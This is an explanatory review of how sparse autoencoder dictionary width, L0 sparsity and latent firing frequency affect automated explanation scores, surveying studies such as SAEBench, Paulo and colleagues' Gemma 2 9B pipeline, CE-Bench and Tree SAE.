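# How dictionary width, sparsity and firing frequency affect explanation scores for sparse autoencoder latents

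## What are dictionary width, L0 and firing frequency, and how is an explanation scored?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents a language model's internal state using a few active units from a large dictionary. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, train SAEs because these units, called latents, often respond to one recognizable kind of text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. A dictionary may hold millions of latents, far more than people can inspect by hand, so a second language model writes a short description of each one. An explanation score measures how well that description predicts where the latent fires.

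Researchers use explanation scores to compare dictionaries that differ in how many latents they have, how many are active at once and how often each one fires. These quantities are arithmetically related, so a change in one usually changes another, and a difference in scores rarely has a single obvious cause.

### Why single neurons are hard to describe

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each number in a layer is the output of one neuron, so the neuron is the obvious unit to study. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe every neuron in the older model GPT-2 and then scored the descriptions. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had a description that scored at least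 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

However, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, which no short sentence covers. A likely cause is superposition, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically. A layer with 512 neurons can have at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. To represent more concepts than that, a network has to give them overlapping directions, each a mixture of neurons. This works as long as few of the concepts occur at the same time, but it means that each neuron helps represent many concepts.

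Bricken and colleagues tried to train a language model without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain why with a small calculation. Suppose that four equally common, mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token, and that the network has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires on the first feature alone, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favors the polysemantic neuron. A sparse autoencoder need not have the same incentive, because its training loss is the squared error in reconstructing the activations, not the error in predicting the next token.

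In the same study, a blinded annotator rated latents much higher than neurons. The median latent scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could form no hypothesis about it.

### What the autoencoder computes

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries and let the dictionary have $n$ latents. The encoder turns $x$ into a vector $z$ of $n$ latent values, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

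$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one latent's direction in activation space, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the active latents' directions plus a constant. The function $\sigma$ makes most entries of $z$ exactly zero. Usually $n$ is much larger than $d$. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and the dictionaries in Gemma Scope, an open collection from Google DeepMind, have from 16,384 to about a million latents. Many papers call the latents "features", but Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, prefer "latent" for the learned unit, which distinguishes it from the concept that the language model is supposed to represent.

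Training minimizes a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes latent activity, with $\lambda$ setting the penalty's weight relative to the error. When there are more latents than dimensions, many different $z$ reconstruct the same $x$ equally well, and the penalty favors those with few active entries. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and researchers control it in several ways.

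The early autoencoders used a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and an L1 penalty, in which $S(z)$ is the sum of the latents' values. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active. The L1 penalty provides a useful gradient, but it penalizes the size of a latent's value as well as whether the latent is active, which pushes active latents' values below what an accurate reconstruction needs. It also controls L0 only indirectly, since the researcher has to choose $\lambda$, train the autoencoder, and measure the resulting L0.

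Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK: keep the $k$ largest encoder outputs and set the rest to zero. L0 is then $k$ by construction, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. A third method, JumpReLU, gives every latent its own threshold $\theta$. An encoder output above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero:

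$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(u) = u \ \text{ if } u > \theta, \quad 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Here the penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of active latents, which can vary from token to token. It doesn't depend on how strongly those latents activate. Because the count changes in steps, its ordinary gradient can't be used to adjust the threshold. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates how the expected loss changes with the threshold, using encoder outputs close to it.

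For a given training method and width, fewer active latents normally mean a worse reconstruction. Reconstruction fidelity is how close $\hat{x}$ is to $x$, or how close the language model's predictions stay to the originals when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$. The second is often measured by loss recovered, $(H^* - H_0)/(H_{orig} - H_0)$, where $H_{orig}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is its loss with the activations set to zero. High values can mislead because zeroing the activations often makes $H_0$ very large. A 16-million-latent dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet with the reconstruction in place GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

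### How width and L0 fix the average firing frequency

Dictionary width is $n$, the number of latents. The firing frequency $f_i$ of latent $i$, also known as its density, is the share of tokens on which the latent is active. To see how these relate to L0, picture a grid with one row for each latent and one column for each of $T$ tokens, and write $a_{it} = 1$ where latent $i$ is active on token $t$ and 0 elsewhere. The average of row $i$ is $f_i$. The average of the column totals is L0. Both come from the same grid, and the order of adding does not matter:

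$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{it} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{it} = L0$$

In any dictionary, the firing frequencies of all latents sum to L0, so the mean frequency is $L0/n$. With an L0 of 50, the mean is 0.31% at 16,384 latents, or about one token in 330, and 0.038% at 131,072 latents, or about one in 2,600. With an L0 of 640 and 65,536 latents, it is 0.98%.

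| L0 | n = 4,096 | n = 16,384 | n = 65,536 | n = 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.49% | 0.12% | 0.031% | 0.015% |
| 50 | 1.2% | 0.31% | 0.076% | 0.038% |
| 640 | 16% | 3.9% | 0.98% | 0.49% |

Widening a dictionary and lowering its L0 both make the average latent fire less often. Multiplying the width by eight at fixed L0 lowers the mean firing frequency exactly as much as dividing L0 by eight at fixed width. If scores rise when a dictionary is widened at fixed L0, the cause could therefore be the width or the lower mean frequency, and the wider dictionary may also have split broad latents into narrower ones (feature splitting). *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for sparse autoencoders, targeted L0 values from 20 to 640 at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000. Across those targets, the mean frequency varies by a factor of 512.

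The identity gives only the mean firing frequency, and individual latents vary widely around it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran 131,072-latent dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of web text. Their L0 values, between 30 and 66 depending on the layer, imply that the average latent fires about 2,300 to 5,000 times in such a sample. Yet 30% of the latents fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired. On text closer to the autoencoders' training data, only 1% never fired, so a latent's firing frequency depends on the text used to measure it. Some latents fire far more often than average. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of the latents in a dictionary of this width fire on more than 10% of tokens. That is at most 78 latents, but 78 latents firing on 10% of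 tokens each would contribute almost 8 to L0.

Dead latents, which never fire on a large sample, also distort the average firing frequency, $L0/n$, because they count towards $n` but add nothing to L0. Gao and colleagues cite a dictionary with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million are live. Its live latents therefore fire, on average, 2.8 times as often as $L0/n$.

### From activations to a description

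Suppose a latent fires strongly on the names of string instruments, such as "violin" and "cello", and weakly on "bow" or "strings" in text about music. The pipeline of Paulo and colleagues would treat it as follows.

The pipeline first runs the language model over a large sample of text, 10 million tokens in this case, and records the latent's value on every token. A latent that fires on 0.03% of tokens yields about 3,000 firing tokens. The pipeline then selects 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent fires, marks the firing tokens and lists the strength of each. An explainer model (Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta) reads the marked passages and writes a short description, such as "names of string instruments". Finally, a scorer model receives the description and other passages without the latent's values, and uses the description to predict where the latent fires.

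The description depends on which passages the explainer reads. If it reads only passages where the latent fires most strongly, it may write "violins and cellos in orchestras" and miss the weak activations on "bow". If it reads passages from the full range of activation strengths, it may miss the pattern and write something vague about music. Paulo and colleagues found both problems. For a latent that fires on "buffer" and related words, a description based on the strongest passages scored 0.74 on detection, and one based on the full range scored 0.93. For a latent about food and leftovers, the full range produced a muddled sentence about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, compared with 0.89 for the strongest passages. On average, descriptions based on the full range scored slightly higher.

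The same pipeline is still in use: *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to a random sample of 200 latents.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation, introduced by Bills and colleagues, is the oldest of the scores. The scorer model reads the description and a passage and predicts the latent's value on every token. For "She tuned her cello before the concert", it should predict a high value on "cello" and zero elsewhere. The score is the correlation between predicted and true values across all test tokens, so perfect is 1 and a description unrelated to the latent should score about 0. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a typical version, in which values run from 0 to 10 and the test uses five 64-token fragments on which the latent fires strongly and five random ones.

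Detection is an easier task for the scorer, which reads whole passages and answers yes or no to whether the latent fires anywhere in each. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as accuracy, the number of passages judged correctly divided by the number in the test. Paulo and colleagues use 100 passages where the latent is active, ten from each tenth of its range of strengths, and 100 where it is inactive. A scorer that accepts 86 of the active passages and rejects 96 of the inactive ones gets 182 out of 200, or 0.91, compared with an average of 0.5 for random guessing.

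In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the latent fires on those tokens. If the latent fires on "cello" in "She tuned her cello before the concert", a mark on "before" is wrong. In a July 2024 post, the research group EleutherAI created the wrong cases by marking random non-firing tokens. The number of marks matched the latent's average number of firing tokens per passage. Chance is again 0.5 when right and wrong cases are equally common.

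When Paulo and colleagues paired latents with random descriptions, the median scores were close to these chance levels, at 0.51 for detection, 0.51 for fuzzing and −0.02 for simulation. Descriptions from Llama 3.1 70B reached medians of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.29. A detection score of 0.74 is about halfway between guessing and a perfect score, but this comparison doesn't apply to unbalanced tests. SAEBench's version uses 14 passages, 10 of them random, so a scorer that always answers "no" would get about 0.71 without reading the description. Random passages also seldom contain near misses, which favors descriptions that are too broad.

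A description can do well on one score and badly on another because the tasks differ. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent for web addresses with query parameters whose description scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could easily recognize a marked address but could not predict which part of an address the latent would fire on. Another latent, for verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because its description identified the right kind of word but was too vague about the surrounding text. Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Simulation also takes about 105,000 input tokens for 100 passages, compared with 17,000 for detection and 20,000 for fuzzing, which is a strong reason to use detection or fuzzing for sweeps over many dictionaries.

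To test whether any of these scores match human judgment, the same team had people rate 81 descriptions against 700 contexts, on a four-point scale from "not related to the text" to a full account of the firing tokens. The Spearman correlation with the ratings, which compares rankings, was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. All three scores clearly track something that people recognize as a good description. Their order is less certain, because with only 81 descriptions the approximate 95% intervals overlap, at about 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.43 to 0.73 for simulation. The rating scale also had no grade for descriptions that cover text where the latent doesn't fire, so the agreement is weak evidence about overly broad descriptions.

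An explanation score depends on the models that write and test the description as well as on the latent. When Paulo and colleagues had the smaller Llama 3.1 8B write the descriptions, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.70, and it fell by the same amount when the small model did the scoring instead. Some latents score low because their effect on the output is easier to describe than the input that activates them. One latent in Gemma 2 9B, with a detection score of 0.6, makes the model produce words related to reputation but follows no simple pattern in the preceding text. Testing latents without descriptions removes part of the dependence on models. In the intruder task of *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), a language model reads five passages, four that activate the latent and one that does not, and has to pick the odd one out, which random guessing would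 do one time in five.

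## Do wider dictionaries contain latents that are easier to explain?

In an early comparison, Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionary width made little difference to average simulation scores. They trained dictionaries on Pythia-70M, a small open model whose activation vectors have 512 entries. The dictionaries had between 256 and 4,096 latents, or half to eight times the number of entries. Average scores were similar even for dictionaries with fewer latents than entries, although the smaller dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately.

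Later studies, on larger models and with much wider dictionaries, have mostly found a small rise in explanation scores with width, and the 2023 experiment could easily have missed one. The first five latents in one of its dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The study's main comparison with other methods used 150 latents per method. With that spread and sample size, two averages would have to differ by about 0.06 to stand out from sampling noise. The study also used the same sparsity penalty for every width, so L0 could differ between dictionaries.

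### How much scores rise when L0 stays similar

Paulo and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,384 and 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B. They used Llama 3.1 70B to write and test the descriptions. The table gives each dictionary's median score, with the interquartile range in brackets, alongside three baselines.

| What the descriptions cover | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Latents paired with random descriptions | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |
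| Latents of an untrained autoencoder | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
| Neurons, counting only the 32 most active on each token | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) |
| 16,384 latents | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
| 131,072 latents | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |

An eightfold increase in width raised the median score by 0.03 on fuzzing and 0.04 on detection, or about 0.01 for each doubling. The whole distribution moved up, including the lower quartile. The study's test set held a little over 500 latents. If each median comes from about that many latents, the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.01, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

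Moving from neurons to the narrower dictionary of 16,384 latents raised both medians by 0.11, and multiplying the number of latents by eight added only about a third of that. Routine choices in the scoring pipeline affect scores as much as width does. When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer 10 passages instead of 40, the wider dictionary's medians fell to 0.73 and 0.71, almost the level of the narrower one. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the descriptions, the median detection score fell to 0.70, the same as the narrower dictionary's. We can therefore learn very little about width by comparing scores from two studies that used different widths and different prompts.

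A dictionary of about 262,000 latents for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.81 on fuzzing and 0.83 on detection, well above either Gemma dictionary. However, the comparison includes no narrower Llama dictionary, so the higher scores could come from the model, the layers or the training method rather than its width.

L0 hardly changed between the two Gemma widths, averaging about 39 across the model's 42 layers in the narrower dictionaries and 43 in the wider ones. With eight times as many latents, the average latent went from firing on about one token in 420 to about one in 3,000. The share of latents that fired fewer than 200 times in 10 million tokens rose from about 10% to 30%, which Paulo and colleagues take as a sign that the wider dictionary had learned more latents specific to particular datasets. Because the wider dictionaries' higher scores came with a sevenfold fall in mean frequency, this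 comparison can't separate the effect of width from that of frequency.

The broadest evidence on width comes from SAEBench, for which Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs under matched conditions. Three of the designs are ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU. The other four are:

- BatchTopK, which keeps the largest encoder outputs across a whole batch of tokens, so that some tokens get more active latents than others
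- Gated, which decides whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires
- P-anneal, which gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training so that it comes closer to counting active latents
- Matryoshka, which trains nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own, so that the smallest portion has to learn general latents

Each design has three widths, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, with six L0 targets per width. The dictionaries represent the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads and adds to, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Every dictionary was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. To score a dictionary, GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions for 1,000 non-dead latents and used them in the 14-passage version of the detection test.

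Karvonen and colleagues averaged the results for L0 values between 40 and 200 and found that scores generally rose with width in all seven designs. That agreement has some value as evidence because automated scores have often failed to separate one design from another. They also scored the Gemma Scope dictionaries at three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and scores improved consistently with width there too. Google DeepMind had trained those dictionaries on different data and for longer, so the trend does not depend on a single training recipe, although the scorer and the test were the same.

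Dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty did not hit their L0 targets exactly, so part of the change in their explanation scores with width could reflect differences in L0. TopK dictionaries avoid this problem, but their latents still fire less often on average as width increases.

Karvonen and colleagues plot the rise but describe only its direction in words, so the medians for Gemma 2 9B remain the clearest guide to its size. Their benchmark could detect a very small effect because it averages scores over 1,000 latents. If individual scores vary about as much as they did for Gemma 2 9B, the standard error of that average is around 0.005, and a difference of 0.02 between two dictionaries would be clear. That difference would be impossible to notice in any single latent, because each is scored on only 14 passages and one changed answer moves its score by 0.07.

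### How training and measurement affect the trend

SAEBench trained dictionaries of every width on the same amount of text. Training computation grows in proportion to width, so the 65,000-latent dictionaries used about 16 times as much as the 4,000-latent ones. With the same computation as the 4,000-latent dictionaries, they would have seen only about 31 million tokens each. SAEBench also tested 16,000-latent dictionaries at several points during training and found that many metrics had made most of their gains by 50 million tokens and improved slowly afterwards. A wide dictionary stopped at 31 million tokens would probably lose some of its advantage.

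With a fixed amount of text, each latent in a wider dictionary has fewer activations to train on. At an L0 of 80, 500 million tokens produce 40 billion latent activations, which is an average of about 9.8 million per latent in a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 610,000 in one of 65,536. In the first version of SAEBench, released in December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that explanation scores kept rising on average throughout training, so the widest dictionaries may have had the most room to improve. The SAEBench result is therefore good evidence about which width to choose for a given amount of text, but weaker evidence about how widths would compare if each dictionary were trained until its scores stopped improving.

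Training problems can also distort comparisons between dictionaries. In the first version of the benchmark, ReLU dictionaries appeared to suffer least from feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on cases where a more specific latent fires instead. Karvonen and colleagues then improved the training method and found that ReLU dictionaries suffered most. They attribute the original result to a large number of dead latents. Explanation scores rose with width in both versions.

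Extra latents do not always improve a dictionary's reconstructions, which it is trained to make accurate. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba, with L0 targets of 80 and 160. For the outputs of the model's attention layers, the wider dictionaries preserved the model's predictions less reliably than the narrower ones at the same L0. At layer 2, the wider dictionary also reconstructed the attention output unusually poorly. He and colleagues suggest that the extra latents had split stable patterns into finer but less consistent pieces, though they did not test this. They compared the widths on reconstruction, so their results don't show whether the wider dictionary's latents are easier to describe.

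A second benchmark, *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025), appears to confirm the SAEBench trend, but its formula may favor wide dictionaries. The paper tested 15 JumpReLU dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Its method compares a dictionary's responses to the two short stories in each of 5,000 pairs, without using written descriptions of the latents. The second story in each pair describes the opposite of the first. For example, one pair describes an all-powerful computer and a device that can't add two numbers.

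Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ hold each latent's average value over the two stories. The contrastive score is the largest difference found in any single latent:

$$C = \max_i |v_{1,i} - v_{2,i}|$$

The independence score, $I$, is the largest amount by which any latent's combined value, $v_{1,i} + v_{2,i}$, differs from its average over all the pairs. The final score is $C + I - 0.25S$, where $S$ is the dictionary's sparsity measure. The 65,000-latent dictionaries had the highest values of $C$ and $I$ and the lowest values of $S$, so they did best on all three terms.

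The contrastive score takes a maximum over latents, and the largest of many numbers tends to grow with how many there are. If the differences in the score were independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean $\beta$, the expected maximum of $n$ draws would be about $\beta(\ln n + 0.58)$, which is $8.9\beta$ for 4,096 latents and $11.7\beta$ for 65,536. The score would rise by 31% even though the typical latent had not changed. Real latents are neither independent nor exactly exponential, so this is only a rough indication of how large the effect could be. Gulko and colleagues normalize the values before taking the maximum, but the contrastive score in their worked example is 109.3, so the normalization evidently does not hold the values to a fixed range.

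CE-Bench also agrees with SAEBench partly because it was tuned to do so. Gulko and colleagues tried several weights for the sparsity term and kept 0.25 because it matched SAEBench's scores best. Across 48 dictionaries, this raised the rank correlation between the two benchmarks from 0.55 to 0.71. CE-Bench may be useful as a substitute for SAEBench's explanation scores that takes little compute, but it adds little independent evidence about width.

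### Widening a dictionary without making its latents rarer

In the comparisons at similar L0, wider dictionaries had more latents, and those latents fired less often on average. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test of which difference matters, because L0 was raised in proportion to width. They trained dictionaries on layer 5 of GPT-2 small with 6,144, 24,576 and 49,152 latents and set L0 to 8, 32 and 64 respectively, so the mean firing frequency is 0.13%, or one token in 768, in all three.

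The experiment compares Matryoshka dictionaries with a new design, the Tree SAE, which arranges latents in levels. A latent at a higher level can have a parent at a lower one, and it can fire only when its parent does. For example, a parent might respond to company names in general and its children to particular kinds of company. Cao and colleagues built versions of both designs with two and four levels and scored their latents with an automated procedure based on the work of Bills and Paulo.

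Explanation scores showed no general rise with width in a comparison of Tree SAEs and Matryoshka dictionaries. The Tree SAE scored higher than the Matryoshka dictionary at 6,144 latents, but the two performed about equally at larger widths. The four-level Tree SAE did slightly worse at 49,152 latents. Matryoshka scores may have improved somewhat as the gap closed, but the Tree SAE showed no sign of a steady gain from width.

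A simple model shows what this would mean. Suppose that the average score $s$ changes by $a$ with each doubling of width and by $b$ with each doubling of L0:

$$s = c + a\log_2 n + b\log_2 L0$$

Widening a dictionary at fixed L0, as SAEBench does, measures $a$. Widening it while raising L0 in proportion, as Cao and colleagues do, measures $a + b$. If that sum is close to zero, then $b$ is about $-a$ and the formula becomes

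$$s = c + a\log_2 \frac{n}{L0} = c - a\log_2 \bar{f}$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the mean firing frequency. In that case, all that matters for the average score is how rare the latents are. An eightfold increase in width would help exactly as much as an eightfold reduction in L0, and it would not help at all if L0 rose by the same factor.

The Tree SAE results fit this account but do not establish it. The increase in width could have raised scores for some reason unrelated to rarity, while the eightfold increase in L0 lowered them by the same amount. More comparisons of average scores would not rule this out, because changing width, L0 or mean frequency always changes at least one of the other two. A better test would compare the scores of latents that fire equally often but come from dictionaries of different widths. Most dictionaries contain both rare and common latents, so matching latents should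 be easy to find.

The effect may also be too small for this experiment to detect. The experiment covers an eightfold range of widths, the same as in the Gemma 2 9B comparison, where the median detection score rose by 0.04. A change that small could easily go unnoticed in a plot with only three widths, especially with a different model and scoring procedure.

Latents can also differ widely in firing frequency when the mean is constant. In the two-level Tree SAE with 24,576 latents, about 26 of the 32 active latents come from the first level, which has 6,144 latents, and 6 come from the second, which has 18,432. First-level latents therefore fire on 0.42% of tokens on average and second-level latents on 0.033%, a thirteenfold difference. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that Tree SAEs have more dead latents than other designs. If the share of dead latents differs between widths, the mean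 firing frequency of live latents was not held constant.

### How the effect compares with the spread within one dictionary

The table lists the comparisons of explanation scores. It leaves out the CE-Bench and Qwen3 dictionary results, which do not measure explanations. The third column gives the number of latents divided by the number of entries in the activation vector, because a width of 4,096 is wide for a small model but narrow for a large one.

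| Comparison | Latents | Latents per entry | Mean frequency as width grows | Change in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, Pythia-70M | 256 to 4,096 | 0.5 to 8 | Unclear, as L0 was not fixed | Little or none |
| Paulo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | 16,384 to 131,072 | 4.6 to 37 | Falls about sevenfold | Up 0.03 on fuzzing, 0.04 on detection |
| Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 4,000 to 65,000 | 1.8 to 28 | Falls 16-fold at a given L0 | Generally up in all seven designs |
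| Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma Scope | 16,000 to 1 million | 4.6 to 455 | Falls 64-fold at a given L0 | Consistently up |
| Cao and colleagues, GPT-2 small | 6,144 to 49,152 | 8 to 64 | Constant | No general rise |

Width had a consistent direction of effect wherever L0 stayed roughly constant on a Gemma model. This evidence is less varied than the number of dictionaries suggests, because three of the five rows concern the same family of models and two use the same scorer. The main exception is the 2023 result from Cunningham and colleagues. Dictionary width relative to model size does not explain it, because the third column shows that their dictionaries covered the range in which SAEBench found an effect (1.8 to 7 latents per entry, or 4,000 to 16,000 latents in SAEBench). Sampling noise, the uncontrolled L0, the much smaller model and the older scoring method are all more likely reasons.

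Width has only a slight effect on the scores of individual latents. For Gemma 2 9B, the middle half of detection scores spans 0.20 in the narrower dictionary and 0.22 in the wider one, about five times the difference between the two medians. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a random latent from the wider dictionary would score higher than one from the narrower dictionary about 57% of the time on detection and 56% on fuzzing, where 50% would mean no difference.

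Width has a much larger effect on the number of latents that are easy to describe. A quarter of the scored latents in the wider dictionary reached 0.85 or more on detection. If the same share held for all 131,072, about 33,000 would reach that score, compared with fewer than 4,100 in the narrower dictionary. Latents that fire too rarely to be scored would reduce both figures, especially the wider dictionary's. By the same calculation, about 33,000 latents in the wider dictionary would score 0.63 or less, twice as many as the narrower dictionary contains in total. Someone searching the wider dictionary for a well-described latent for a particular concept therefore has far more candidates, but must also sort through more poor descriptions.

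## Does a lower L0 make latents easier to explain?

In most sweeps that vary L0 at a fixed width, dictionaries with fewer active latents get higher explanation scores. On Gemma 2 2B, halving L0 raised the average detection score by about 0.035. By comparison, in a different version of the test on Gemma 2 9B, each doubling of width raised the median score by about 0.01. The effect of L0 is much weaker on the smaller Pythia-160M.

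### Token patterns in GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues varied both the number of latents $n$ and the number of active latents $k$, using TopK dictionaries trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They worried that existing methods gave broad descriptions scores that were too high. For example, Bills and colleagues had found a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but a description covering every "stop" still scored well. This kind of error matters more as latents become more specific. Catching it requires checking many passages where the description wrongly predicts firing, which is very expensive when GPT-4 simulates every token.

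They therefore used an improved version of Neuron-to-Graph, a cheaper method that describes a latent by short token patterns instead of sentences. It works as follows:

1. Take a passage in which the latent fires and find the shortest ending that still activates it at half its original strength or more.
2. Replace each remaining token in turn with a meaningless padding token. If the latent still fires, that position becomes a wildcard, which any token can match.
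3. Insert a padding token at the start to check whether the latent depends on the absolute position in the text.
4. Repeat this for up to 16 activations and combine the resulting patterns.

A latent that fires on "stop" after a negative contraction might get the token pattern "'t stop", which would not match "bus stop". Recall is the share of the latent's activations that its patterns match, measured on another 16 activations. Precision is the share of the patterns' matches on which the latent fires. One latent had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so its patterns were almost always right but missed nearly half of its activations. Another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, so token patterns hardly described it.

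The average latent was generally easier to describe in this way when $n$ was larger and $k$ was smaller. The exception was the dictionary with 2,048 latents and 512 active, whose latents were also easy to describe. In that dictionary, the average latent fires on 25% of tokens, and many fire far more often. A pattern consisting of a single wildcard matches every token, so its recall is 1 and its precision equals the latent's firing frequency $f$. Its F1 score, which combines the two, is

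$$F_1 = \frac{2f}{1+f}$$

An empty description that predicts firing on every token gets an F1 score of 0.89 for a latent that fires on 80% of tokens, but 0.002 for one that fires on 0.1%. Gao and colleagues point out that their precision and recall measure only whether a latent fires, not how strongly. When they informally inspected dictionaries with $k = 512$, they found the latents noticeably less interpretable, despite the easy token patterns.

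A second measurement accounts for activation strength. Gao and colleagues replaced each latent's true values with values predicted from its token patterns, decoded the result, and ran the rest of GPT-2 on it. If the patterns describe the latents well, GPT-2 should still predict text well. Its predictions were better with larger $n$ and smaller $k$. This is stronger evidence for sparsity than precision and recall alone, because a lower $k$ normally makes reconstruction worse, and the better descriptions more than made up for that loss.

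However, Neuron-to-Graph can capture only very simple patterns, so a lower L0 might produce more latents that respond to particular tokens without making the others easier to describe in a sentence. When Gao and colleagues scored 400 random latents per dictionary with language-model explanations, they found it hard to see any trend with $n$ or $k$, although the scores partly distinguished dictionaries with many dense latents from the rest.

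The training method also affected how easy latents were to explain, even when L0 was similar. Recall was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK dictionaries as for ReLU dictionaries of the same width, while precision was only slightly lower. Gao and colleagues attribute this to TopK removing weak, spurious activations.

### Sweeps that use written descriptions

SAEBench covers L0 values from about 20 to 1,000, while earlier work had mostly stayed between 20 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues conclude, as they did in their December 2024 release, that a lower L0 "often helps human interpretability". They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, because some of their other metrics improve as L0 rises.

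*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* extends the evidence to another family of models. Its 90 dictionaries all have 16,384 latents and cover every combination of:

- three language models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B
- five designs: ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU
- six L0 levels: about 50, 80, 160, 320, 520 and 820

The study mainly compared explanation scores with how well latents steer a model's output, but its grid also varied L0 at fixed width. Scores were highest at low L0, particularly for TopK, BatchTopK and ReLU dictionaries, and gradually declined as more latents became active. On Qwen 2.5 3B, TopK and JumpReLU did especially well at low to moderate L0.

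Each dictionary's score is an average over 100 latents. If individual scores vary as much as they did for Gemma 2 9B, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.02. The grid can therefore show a trend across L0 values from 50 to 820 much more reliably than a difference between neighboring values.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, give scores for individual dictionaries, so we can estimate the size of the effect. They trained the dictionaries to study how much data an autoencoder needs and evaluated them with SAEBench's default tests. The table shows their ReLU dictionaries trained on the full 500 million tokens, with a different L1 penalty in each row and the strongest at the top.

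| L1 penalty | Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 latents: L0 | Score | Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 latents: L0 | Score | Pythia-160M, 16,384 latents: L0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.060 | 84 | 0.849 | 107 | 0.844 | 163 | 0.727 |
| 0.040 | 163 | 0.802 | 220 | 0.798 | 241 | 0.733 |
| 0.030 | 271 | 0.785 | 378 | 0.766 | 346 | 0.732 |
| 0.020 | 564 | 0.749 | 804 | 0.723 | 603 | 0.724 |
| 0.015 | 914 | 0.734 | 1,332 | 0.706 | 879 | 0.715 |
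| 0.012 | 1,290 | 0.712 | 1,924 | 0.689 | 1,145 | 0.713 |

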